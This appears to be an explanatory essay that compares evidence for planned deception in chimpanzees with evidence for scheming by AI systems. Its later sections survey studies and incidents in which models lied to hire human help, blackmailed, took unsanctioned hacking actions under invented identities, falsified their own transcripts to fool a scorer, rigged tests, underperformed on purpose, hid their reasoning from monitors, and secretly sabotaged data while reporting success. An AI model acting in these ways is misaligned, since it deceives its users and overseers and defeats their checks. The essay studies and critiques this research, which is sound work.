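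The next day also began with two displays, and the visitors retreated both times. After they left, Santino was active around a log on the island. He then fetched a melon-sized heap of hay from indoors, put it down 8 metres from the visitors' area, and placed some projectiles under it.

An hour later the group came back. Santino was sitting beside the hay and threw a projectile from under it without displaying first. He then went behind the log, 7 metres from another part of the visitors' area, and when the group moved to that part he threw two projectiles he had stored. After the visitors left again, he put two more under the hay, and he threw them when the group returned 20 minutes later. That evening the researchers found twelve pieces of concrete on the island, seven of them hidden.

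Santino threw or stored projectiles on only seven days that season, all within 27 days. The researchers recovered 46 projectiles, of which 35 were hidden: 15 under hay, 18 behind two logs and 2 behind a rock. They saw him hide projectiles on four occasions, always soon after a group had left. They also recorded 16 throws or attempted throws. He displayed before seven of the eight with visible projectiles, but before none of the eight with projectiles from a hiding place.

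### Was it really the first time?

Osvath and Karvonen say it is "close to certain" that Santino's hay pile was a first occurrence. Neither they nor the keepers had ever seen a hay pile on the island before, and people had been monitoring his caches since 1997. This claim is much stronger than most claims of a first use, because a hay pile stays in place until someone clears it away. The keepers could have found an earlier pile without seeing Santino make it, whereas an observer has to be present to notice a baboon's stare.

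The claim is weaker for the other parts of the behaviour. He could have hidden a stone behind a log and thrown it before without leaving any sign, although nobody had ever found a leftover stone there. The researchers also accept that he may have approached visitors calmly with a stone in his hand before. The hay is therefore the better place to look for evidence of planning.

### Luck, habit or plan

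Luck is a possible explanation. Santino sometimes carried hay out of the building to rest on, though he normally put it just outside the door, about 22 metres from the centre of the island and out of view of it. He might have taken some hay further than usual, sat beside it, and kept his projectiles close to him. This fits the first occasion, when he put the hay down before the concrete.

On two of the four occasions when the observer saw him hide projectiles, however, he brought hay from indoors and put it over them, which is hard to explain as making a bed. He also never placed hay behind the logs or the rock, where the projectiles were already out of the visitors' sight. But most of these observations were made after his first success, when a lucky accident could already have become a habit.

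The statistics make the hiding look more certain than it was. Osvath and Karvonen found that 35 of 46 projectiles were hidden, and calculated that luck would produce so many about 0.05% of the time if each had a one-half chance of being hidden. This treats each projectile as a separate decision, but Santino often held more than one. If he put them down in threes, roughly 12 of 15 handfuls were hidden, and luck would produce a split that uneven about 3.5% of the time. However, Osvath and Karvonen note that one half is too high a chance level because natural hiding places cover far less than half of the island, so the true probability is probably between these two figures.

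The concrete behind the logs may have been loose, so he could have broken off the projectiles found there and left them on the spot. The researchers found eight other places with loose concrete and no stored projectiles, which suggests that he preferred the logs. Judging by colour and texture, at least four of the 18 projectiles had almost certainly come from elsewhere. This is a cautious minimum because the concrete is much the same all over the island.

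Habit explains much of what Santino did. He had been storing projectiles for 13 years, and visitors had returned after leaving on the first day, so he had reason to prepare for them. He had also thrown successfully that day after approaching calmly, which could have taught him to leave out the display. But he began the second day by displaying twice, which he should not have done if the calm approach were already a well-learned habit.

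It is much harder to find a reward in Santino's past for covering projectiles with hay. He could have learned separately that hay hides things and that visitors retreat from a displaying chimpanzee, but to use the hay as he did, he had to combine these facts while the visitors were away. The combination was new, though he had had every chance to learn its parts, and Bennett thought this kind of novelty could count as evidence. Santino also hid projectiles behind logs and a rock, but three kinds of cover are far less variety than Bennett wanted.

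Planning seems the best explanation for the hay, mainly because Santino fetched it from indoors and put it within throwing distance of where visitors had been, after they had left. But this conclusion rests on a few days of observing one animal. Osvath and Karvonen also suggest that he may have recombined memories into an imagined scene. The observations offer little evidence for this, because a chimpanzee could expect visitors to come close without picturing them.

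### Were the visitors deceived?

Osvath and Karvonen think that knowing about lines of sight would be enough to explain Santino's hiding places, and that he needed only to predict what the visitors would do. They do not claim that he understood what the visitors believed.

It is less obvious whether the hay fooled anybody. For years Santino had thrown stones from piles in plain view on the shore, so visitors evidently did not always keep away from visible stones. The groups backed away in 2010 because of his display. He never displayed before throwing from a hiding place, so nobody can separate the effect of the hay from the effect of staying calm. To follow Whiten and Byrne's guideline about comparing the target's responses, a researcher would need to know how close visitors came to a calm chimpanzee with visible stones and to a calm one with hidden stones. But Santino threw visible projectiles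 calmly only once, on the first afternoon.

The case also falls outside the 1985 definition, because the visitors were not familiar to Santino, and Whiten and Byrne had set aside deception between species in captivity. The revised definition would include it if the visitors misread his behaviour. His calm approach with the apple meets that condition more clearly than his use of hay, although the hay is better evidence of planning.

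Further observation of Santino has not resolved these doubts. He injured his hip at the start of the 2011 season and neither stored nor threw any projectiles that year, even after he recovered.

Osvath and Karvonen called for experiments on whether chimpanzees in general can plan a future deception. De Waal had already suggested one in 1986, which Whiten and Byrne quoted. An ape would be alone in a room with a video camera, tempted to do something that it knew the experimenter did not allow and that would leave evidence. De Waal predicted that the ape would try to remove the evidence before the experimenter returned. The camera would record the first attempt, and trials in which a permitted act left the same evidence would show how often apes clean up anyway.

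## Do reports of deception by AI systems face the same objections as the primate anecdotes?

De Waal wanted to film an ape alone with a temptation so that researchers would have a record of its first misdeed. People who run AI systems can easily get something close to this, because the software can save every message a system receives and every action it takes. But many of the best-known stories of AI deception, much like those about ME and Figan, reached the public because somebody noticed a striking episode and passed it on.

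Researchers say an AI system is "scheming" when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers or users do not share. A system that openly ignores an instruction or simply gets a fact wrong is not scheming.

This definition of scheming is stricter than Byrne and Whiten's definition of tactical deception, which did not specify what the agent had in mind. Whether an act is scheming depends on the system's aim and whether the system is hiding it, and an observer has to infer both.

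### The ape-language precedent

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. All twelve authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. They thought the risk of scheming serious enough to deserve better evidence, and did not argue that scheming is impossible or unlikely in future.

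The ape-language work began with a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs from Allen and Beatrix Gardner and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, and set out to document every interaction between Nim and his trainers and count the signs. The recordings showed that the trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" consisted of repeated requests for an orange. After Terrace published these results in 1979, funding for ape-language work collapsed.

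A complete record with a count settled a dispute that anecdotes had prolonged. Summerfield and colleagues thought researchers studying AI scheming were repeating the earlier mistakes, and made four criticisms of their work.

### The charges and the replies

"Lessons from a Chimp", a 2025 paper on claims of scheming by AI systems, first objects that much of the evidence is anecdotal. Its main example comes from OpenAI's published document about GPT-4. The model tried to hire a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors, and claimed to have a vision impairment. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model couldn't. The prompts are not public, so outsiders can't check whether the researcher also hinted at the lie. Researchers often add warnings to preliminary results,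 but others tend to omit them when citing the work, as happened with single cases of primate tool use.

Defenders of this research reply that one case is enough to show that something can happen, which is true if the case has no easy alternative explanation. ME's stare always had one, and so does the TaskRabbit story while the prompts are missing. Summerfield and colleagues gave the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. The player may be cheating or may have misjudged the ball, and only a pattern of calls would show which.

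Critics also object that studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions. Some report only that a model sometimes behaved imperfectly, which random variation would produce anyway. One study of models playing chess against a strong program counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, though they may just have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues did accept its finding that OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to answer questions on dangerous topics wrongly, and the models did. This shows that models follow instructions, which is a much less worrying result.

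Whether a report of AI deception needs a control condition depends on its claim. A researcher who says how often a model will deceive needs one, because the right prompt can get a model to do almost anything. But one clear failure is enough to refute a developer's claim that its model always behaves well. Readers go wrong when they treat such a failure as an estimate of how often the model will deceive.

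Summerfield and colleagues also found no clear theory of what would count as evidence for scheming. Current models act only when prompted, so the researcher always sets the scene, as Nim's trainers did. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a model blackmailed a fictional employee in a scenario that put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways of reaching its goal. Summerfield and colleagues suspected that a menacing story can make ordinary confusion look sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert and then told that another was better might waver between the two, and nobody would see that as dangerous.

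Anthropic presented its blackmail scenario as a stress test, not as normal use. It also described four further failures in simulations in 2026 as early warning signs and stated that they are not real incidents. Contrived scenarios are fair for this purpose, since engineers also test bridges with loads they hope the bridges will never carry. But these tests don't show how often models do such things in ordinary work.

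The last objection is to language that credits models with beliefs and intentions. One paper claimed that models often know when researchers are evaluating them, because the models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary conversations. Summerfield and colleagues compared this to saying that an image classifier knows whether its own computer is indoors because it can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones. They also compared a model to an actor, whose villainy on stage tells us little about how he behaves at home. They would use "deception" only when a researcher can show that the system misleads another while keeping an accurate representation of the facts.

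Researchers who study scheming have resisted this charge more than the others. Any definition of strategic deception has to mention what one party believes and what it wants another to believe, so the subject can't be described without mental terms. Thomas met the same problem when he tried to remove the inferences from Altmann's account of baboons. The actor comparison is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that plays a dishonest assistant while connected to somebody's email sends real messages.

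Summerfield and colleagues anticipated the further reply that the possible harm is great enough to justify accepting almost any data as evidence. They answered that the importance of an outcome shouldn't change how people assess the evidence. They are right, but people can assess weak evidence accurately and still act on it, as they do when they leave a building because of an alarm that is usually false. They also conceded that the chimpanzee comparison fails in one respect. AI systems improve every few months, so a study that waits for every possible control may describe models that nobody uses any more.

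### Collecting cases from the public

One response to the objection that laboratory scenarios are contrived is to look for cases in ordinary use. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) did this in *Scheming in the wild*, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, and cited criticisms like those above as a reason. Many of their cases involve AI agents, models that can carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. Here, unlike for the baboons, the word "agent" does not imply that the system is deceiving anybody.

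Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched the social network X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, include a word suggesting scheming or a shocked reaction, and contain either an image or a link to a saved conversation. The search found 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, told to keep anything doubtful, discarded the clearly irrelevant ones and left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the posts and screenshots and scored each out of 9, with instructions to prefer the lower score when unsure. A score of 5 meant clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour for which a mundane explanation was less plausible. The researchers then merged multiple reports of the same event, which reduced the 895 posts that scored 5 or more to 698 incidents.

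They call these incidents "scheming-related" because a case qualifies if the system either acted against someone's intentions or hid something. In the highest-scoring case, an AI agent offered a code change to a widely used software library. When the human maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him, which was hostile but hardly covert. Most of the cases that did involve deception concerned work the system had not done. One coding assistant repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault, then made up data so that the fix would seem to work.

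The table compares this collection with Whiten and Byrne's.

| | 1988 survey | 2026 collection |
|---|---|---|
| Source of reports | 115 primatologists who received a questionnaire | Anyone who posted a screenshot or chat link on X |
| Selection | All 75 records, including doubtful ones | 895 of the 183,420 posts left after the first screening |
| Judge of each case | The observer | A language model |
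| Repeated events | One record could cover many | Many posts could reduce to one incident |
| Reports of nothing happening | A few null replies | None |
| Number of chances for the act to occur | Unknown | Unknown |

The 2026 collection has two advantages over the primate anecdotes. Its rules for accepting a case are written down, and many posts include part of the original exchange, so a sceptic can read what the system wrote instead of relying on somebody's memory. Saved conversations are hard to fake, but screenshots are easier to doctor, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that some reports may not be authentic.

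The screening is less reliable than its validation suggests. Two people rated 52 posts, and Claude's scores agreed with their consensus slightly better than the two agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But the team chose those posts partly to include examples of each behaviour, and chose Claude because it did best of nine models on the same posts. The scoring accepted only about 0.5% of the posts it received. If it had wrongly accepted one in every 400 posts received, those errors would account for about 458 of the 895 accepted posts, or half. A test on 52 posts can't detect an error rate that low. Nearly three-quarters of the final incidents (516 of 698) also had the lowest qualifying score.

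Shaffer Shane and colleagues reported that monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while all posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. More discussion of scheming therefore doesn't fully explain the rise. They named other possible causes, including wider use of AI agents and more attention to well-documented cases. If people gave AI agents five times as many tasks in March as in October, we would expect about five times as many incidents even if the systems behaved as before.

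Reports of deception by AI systems face the objection Bernstein illustrated with dreams, on a larger scale. People rarely post screenshots of an assistant doing what it was told, and nobody knows how many such conversations there were.

Other collections depend on the news. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts press stories about AI by whether harm occurred. It classed a 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research study of scheming as a "hazard", because nobody had reported harm in real use (OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025)). The OECD put the nearly 700 cases from X in a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), and noted that AISI funded the work. Sorting by harm is useful to governments, but it doesn't separate deception from accidents, which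 can do the same damage.

### What 122 runs add

In July 2026 AISI tested how well seven models could solve simulated hacking challenges. It gave them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to measure the most they could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

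As an anecdote, this is no better than the TaskRabbit one. But AISI reviewed all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading, so it also knew about the runs in which nothing similar happened. The table gives the counts by model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

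Readers can use these numbers to estimate and compare rates, which they couldn't do with the 1988 records. Mythos 5 acted this way in about 21% of its runs. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate would plausibly lie between about 11% and 35%. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to such actions, Mythos 5 would account for at least this large a share of them less than 2% of the time.

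We can also conclude little from some of the zeros. If the five other models had about nine runs each, a model with Mythos 5's 21% rate would still show nothing in nine runs about 12% of the time. Nobody could make this calculation for Dugmore's report that he had seen no deception in lemurs.

However, the runs were not independent. One AI agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI says that the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity. The behavior may therefore have started independently in fewer than 9 of the 9 runs, just as several chimpanzees using the same trick might all have learned it from one. This dependence makes the range of 11% to 35% too narrow. To calculate a better range, an investigator would have to trace which runs influenced which, and could use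 the logs to try.

AISI also found that an error in some of the task instructions led agents to wrongly conclude that no permitted solution existed. This may have pushed them towards forbidden solutions, although some agents with correct instructions used them too. Comparing how often each group did so would show how much the error mattered. AISI has since built a simulated version of such a situation, and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in it more often than earlier OpenAI models. Dennett had similarly recommended that primatologists set up situations to test their subjects.

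The log also helps answer the objection to mentalistic language. Danto suggested that a baboon staring at an empty valley may be mistaken, but an AI agent can hardly be mistaken about identities it has just invented. The record of their creation comes close to the evidence Summerfield and colleagues asked for, which would show that the system represented the truth while presenting something else.

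A version of Danto's doubt still applies, though. AISI could not tell when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it took the situation for a fictional test. If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, it would still have tried to deceive him, but the attempt would not show that it was willing to deceive a real person.

### Reading motive from the logs

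In another incident that July, OpenAI had given thousands of AI agents hacking tasks, some of them accidentally impossible. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research. They asked what the agents were trying to achieve, which primatologists could hardly investigate from a recorded anecdote.

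METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the working notes that many models write before they act. METR concluded that the agents' attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the automated scorer worked. The order of events is evidence against the idea that they wanted to steal the answers, because they had worked out within hours how to produce the codes that counted as answers. They kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the codes.

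METR understood that OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents were therefore trying to hide something from a check that did not exist, and their behaviour makes sense only because they mistakenly expected one. An observer who saw only the actions might have found them pointless.

Redwood Research (2026), which published the same report, states that at least 20% of the agents studied expressed clear interest in altering their own transcripts. In every case the investigators saw, the stated aim was to fool the scorer, not a human. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. They recognised that it was out of scope and unethical, and gave helping the group as a reason.

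METR acknowledged the weaknesses of this evidence. Three people spent six days at OpenAI with far more text than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The data missed a small part of the relevant activity. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents being studied had successfully falsified, though only on a small scale. Field primatologists did not have to worry that the animals would alter their notes.

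OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and it limited METR to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with AI companies and that this affected some of its drafting judgements, though it stood by its conclusions. An investigator who depends on the owner's goodwill has a reason to be gentle that Washburn did not list, and readers should allow for it.

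### What a complete log can't settle

Several objections to the primate anecdotes don't apply to AI systems when an investigator has logs of every run and reviews them all. The investigator doesn't have to trust an observer's memory, guess how often nothing happened, or wonder which incidents went unreported. The logs also record the sequence of moves, which Dennett thought essential. These advantages depend on someone reading the logs. AISI's team started reading them because its security monitoring detected unusual network traffic, and the institute is now searching its past evaluations for any similar behaviour that went unnoticed.

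Selection can also occur at publication. An institution that logs everything may publish only the evaluations that went badly, and a reader who hears about 10 runs in 122 doesn't know how many other evaluations had no such runs. The total number of evaluations matters as much as the number of minutes did for the grooming baboon.

Motive is harder to establish than the METR review might suggest, because a model's notes need not include its reasons. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models often did not reason about it in their chain of thought or reliably admit it when asked. This weakens another kind of evidence, the "confessions" that systems in the X collection often make when users confront them. A model that confesses may only be agreeing with an angry user.

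A conflict between a model's notes and its actions still needs an explanation. In a test where models continued an earlier attempt at sabotage, AISI found that Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as benign in 65% of the relevant cases, compared with 5–8% for two earlier models. AISI did not know why. It also warned that models may detect that they are being tested, which would make their behaviour a poor guide to what they do elsewhere. Terrace could see the trainers' cues in his recordings, but a model might respond to a feature of the test that nobody has thought to look for.

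The log of a run also starts too late to show whether a trick is new. During training, developers reward some of an AI agent's outputs, which makes similar ones more likely, so a trick that first appears in the log may have been rewarded many times before. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. METR left the earlier incidents from training out of its own review, so it could infer what the agents were trying to do but not how they had come to do it. To learn that about a baboon, Strum would have had to follow it from infancy, whereas an AI agent's developer may still have the training records.

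## What would show that an AI system's deception was planned?

An AI developer's records can include the text a system learned from, the tasks it practised on and the score for each attempt. Before searching them, an investigator has to decide what would count as a first occurrence, and for a language model there are three possibilities.

### Three kinds of first time

A language model first learns to predict a huge quantity of text. Developers then train it with rewards in a process called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely, much as Thorndike's law of effect would predict. A deceptive act can therefore be new because no training text described it, because training never rewarded it, or because the model had never produced it before.

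Training text matters because a model can copy a trick it has read about, as Plooij copied the trick he saw Pom's mother play. For most leading models, only the developer can search that text. The Olmo 3 models are an exception, since their makers publish the whole training process and release copies of the model from each stage, which is why Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) chose them for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. But a search for particular words will miss the same trick described in other words. It might show that no text described a flaw in brand-new software, but it could hardly show that a model had never read about someone lying about their work.

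Text can also influence behaviour without describing the act in question. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained the model Llama-3.3-70B on about 19,000 invented documents in which AI systems that cheat on their tests also judge ethical questions by consequences. They then rewarded the model for cheating on coding tests. Afterwards it judged moral questions by consequences much more often, although they had not rewarded it for doing so. Neither the documents nor the rewards had much effect alone.

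It is easier to check whether training ever rewarded a lie. A developer can look through saved attempts for similar lies and see how they scored. But the score usually applies to a whole attempt, so if a model repairs a program and lies about how it did so, training may reinforce the lie along with the repair, even if the scorer never looked at the lie. An investigator therefore has to search for lies in successful attempts, not just for lies that somebody meant to reward.

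To find out whether a model has produced an act before, researchers can give the same task to a copy saved before training. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, compared a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, before and after training on simulated workplace tasks. The model could complete every task honestly but could earn more by breaking a stated rule. In a software-repair task, its reported scores rose almost to the maximum while it repaired less. On some tasks, the trained model broke rules the original had never broken.

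"Never" here means never in a limited number of attempts. Shen's main comparisons used 48 attempts at each stage, and a model that breaks a rule in 2% of attempts has a 38% chance of never breaking it in 48. One comparison covered nine tasks on which the original model had shown no violations, with four attempts per task. If the model broke the rule a fifth of the time on one of those tasks, it would still have a 41% chance of showing no violations there. Choosing tasks because they showed no violations makes such chance results more likely, so some of these violations may not have been new.

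Training logs can sometimes contain the first occurrence of a behavior, which Goodall could never be sure she had seen. Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on coding tasks. They expected that cheating on some of the tests would take careful reasoning, but the model learned to replace bash, the program that runs commands, with a dummy that always reported success. If the logs are complete, someone could find the attempt in which it first did this and read what it wrote beforehand.

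### Does rewarding one trick teach others?

A lie can be new in all three senses and still come from habit, if a habit that training rewarded has spread to new situations. Several groups have studied whether this happens with reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before its tests can fail. Developers often reward this by accident, and the studies ask whether a model trained that way goes on to deceive people in other tasks.

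Much of this work follows *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic researchers published in November 2025. According to Golechha and colleagues, the researchers gave a Claude model information about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through invented documents, and then rewarded it on Anthropic's own coding tasks. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests, including by sabotage and by faking agreement with their training. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

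Outsiders could not repeat the study on Claude, because Anthropic keeps the model and its training tasks private. Golechha and colleagues at AISI rebuilt the study with Olmo 3 and gpt-oss models and about 70,000 invented documents describing three cheats. In one of their tests, the model acts as a trading assistant. It learns that the firm will expand the assistant's role if one more human manager is found to have broken the rules, and it can invent a violation. After training, two versions of the smaller Olmo model framed a manager in 65% and 39% of tests, and two versions of the larger one did so in 25% and 15%.

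For comparison, Golechha and colleagues also trained copies on the same tasks with the cheats disabled. Across all the tests, misbehaviour clearly increased in the larger model. The increase was less clear in the smaller model, because its comparison copy had also drifted towards misbehaviour. Rates on the other tests were mostly below 10%. Neither gpt-oss model learned to cheat from the documents alone. The researchers picked the saved copy from just after cheating peaked, so the figures don't describe a typical stage of training.

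Jose and Stastny got a more consistent result with Llama-3.3-70B, which they trained five times on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. The model misbehaved more in other tasks as it began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat. When they added an instruction saying that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still learned to cheat, but it behaved about as well in other tasks as models that hadn't learned to cheat.

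They then tried to get the same protection from documents that described cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model spoke well of cheating afterwards, but it misbehaved more than it did without the documents. Average misbehaviour scores were 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with the documents and 0.25 to 0.36 in the five runs without them. If the documents made no difference, the chance of the four highest scores all coming from the runs with documents would be about 0.8%, because there are 126 ways to choose four runs from nine.

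Yudelson and colleagues found almost no such spread. Their two models, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, learned to cheat on many kinds of coding tasks and tried to cheat more often on new ones. They scored about zero on the six misalignment tests from the Anthropic study, apart from one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. The researchers also told the models during training that cheating was evil, hoping that disobedience would spread, but it didn't. Both models can become broadly misaligned when researchers train them directly on examples of bad behaviour.

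A fourth experiment shows why the comparison group matters. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded gpt-oss-20b for cheating, using some of the same coding tasks. In a version they had first trained to follow a written list of rules, lying rose on a separate honesty test. But lying also rose after training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks not designed to reward cheating. Without this comparison, the increase would have looked like a consequence of cheating. However, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that deception about tools rose during training in a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to cheat, and fell in a comparison version.

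Rewarding an AI system for cheating can lead it to deceive in tasks that look quite different, but often doesn't. Published results may also exaggerate how often it does. A commenter on the post by Yudelson and colleagues claimed that several earlier attempts to produce the effect had failed and were never published. Bernstein raised the same objection to the dream questionnaire.

### Rerunning the same moment

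Researchers can avoid Dennett's dilemma between luck and habit when they study AI models. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while people use it. The model therefore carries nothing it learned from one run to the next, unless someone trains it further or it reads notes from earlier runs. Researchers can repeat a test many times to rule out luck without giving the model any practice.

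Researchers can also restart an AI system's run halfway through. *Thought Branches* (2025) used Anthropic's blackmail scenario with four models, collected 20 written chains of reasoning from each that ended in blackmail, and reran each chain 100 times from every sentence. If each chain had 50 sentences, this would take 100,000 reruns per model. Researchers can then estimate how much a sentence contributed by comparing how often blackmail follows with and without it. Record 73, by contrast, describes a single stare that no one can rerun.

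Reruns alone don't separate habit from planning. To do that, researchers can change one fact and keep everything else the same, for example by making a lie useless or telling the model that someone will check. *Why did my model do that?* reports such an experiment with Kimi K2.5, which had to improve a company's email to investors. The files showed that the company's main client was using its product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi added unrequested warnings in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something harmless, it never added them. When they removed a statement that people rarely reviewed the logs, the rate fell to 51%.

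A fact may still matter even if changing it makes no difference. Moving the company's client from Myanmar to Sweden hardly affected Kimi's behaviour at first (65% against 59%). After the researchers had removed several other reasons for concern, the same change reduced the rate from 19% to 3%, because a stronger reason had been hiding its effect. Removing a motive may also have unintended effects, such as making the scene less believable.

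### Deception or confusion?

Language models make many mistakes, so an investigator has to ask whether a false statement was intentional. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that the line between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals is blurred in the incidents they collected. Danto raised a similar doubt about ME, but researchers can test this one in language models.

The clearest test in *Why did my model do that?* involved DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. R1 had to complete a simple maths test and then say whether it had noticed anything suspicious about the materials. The files included a note, apparently from an earlier copy of R1, in which the copy explained that it had made the questions too easy to stop anyone from accurately assessing the models for use in autonomous weapons. In 46.9% of runs, R1 answered that it had noticed nothing.

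R1 evidently understood that the question about the materials covered the note. The researchers checked this with a version in which the earlier copy had tampered with the test for fun, which gave R1 little reason to protect the copy. R1 then hid the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs.

R1's motive was less obvious. When the note came from a human whistleblower with the same concern about weapons, R1 hid the tampering in only 7.4% of runs. It expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%), so the difference was not simply due to greater trust in a copy of itself. R1 often wrote in its reasoning that it should be consistent with what the earlier copy had done. When the researchers repeatedly replaced such sentences as R1 wrote them, the rate of hiding the tampering fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. R1's attempt to be consistent with its supposed past behaviour thus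 explains part of the deception, and few people would have guessed this motive from the answer alone.

Other cases remain open. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, concludes that Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because it tends towards less effortful courses of action. The researchers found no signs that it believed it was going against the user's wishes, but confounding factors meant they could not rule this out. More broadly, researchers currently lack examples that they can confidently label as honest or deceptive, which they need to test whether a deception detector works (Smith and Chughtai, 2025).

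It can also be hard to tell confusion from intent. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded their rule-trained models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models then reasoned that the rules didn't apply, in one case calling a home-made blade "just a small weapon". The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers after the same training. Misunderstandings that always favour the rewarded answer are not ordinary mistakes, but an investigator who read only one such passage might think the model had misunderstood its rules.

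### How far to trust the reasoning

Sometimes a model states a plan in its written reasoning. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put Gemini 3.1 Pro in charge of a fictional experiment to which it had objected. Gemini noted that cancelling the job would alert the team, and wrote, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." It then replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros and reported a successful run. Gemini intervened secretly in 11 of 20 trials. Ten other models did so in none of their 200 trials, though the researchers had developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini.

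However, Gemini wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that the scenario might be a test. It acted secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. The rates are close, but with so few runs they would probably look similar even if suspicion had a large effect. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down, so even a plan stated in its reasoning may be poor evidence of what it would do outside a test.

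Models also differ in whether they write that they intend to cheat. In the experiments by Yudelson and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, while Kimi K2.5 never said so explicitly. Golechha and colleagues found runs in which a model worked on the problem honestly in its reasoning and then cheated anyway.

Evidence from a model's written reasoning may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes escaped OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage the testers had requested. OpenAI stressed that these findings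 come largely from tests that instruct the model to hide, and that the company has seen no sign of messages concealed in innocent-looking text.

OpenAI also reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The drop probably partly reflects better behaviour, but it is harder to interpret if Astra also reveals less of what it is doing. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond written reasoning.

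One way to test whether an AI system planned a deception is to examine its internal activity, the numbers it computes as it produces each word. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found, with GPT-4o, that this activity can differ in models that researchers have trained to cheat. But inferring motives from it is much harder. In an Anthropic study, an AI system had to judge whether a particular edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Versions with tools for reading that model's internal activity did no better than one that saw only the transcript. For now, changing the situation and running the model again seems more reliable than examining its internal activity.

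### One case, every test

Lynch and colleagues published transcripts and rerun rates for an experiment to which most of the primate tests can be applied. They asked models to grade 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help induce distress in AI systems or maintain a surveillance programme. The models had to say whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant".

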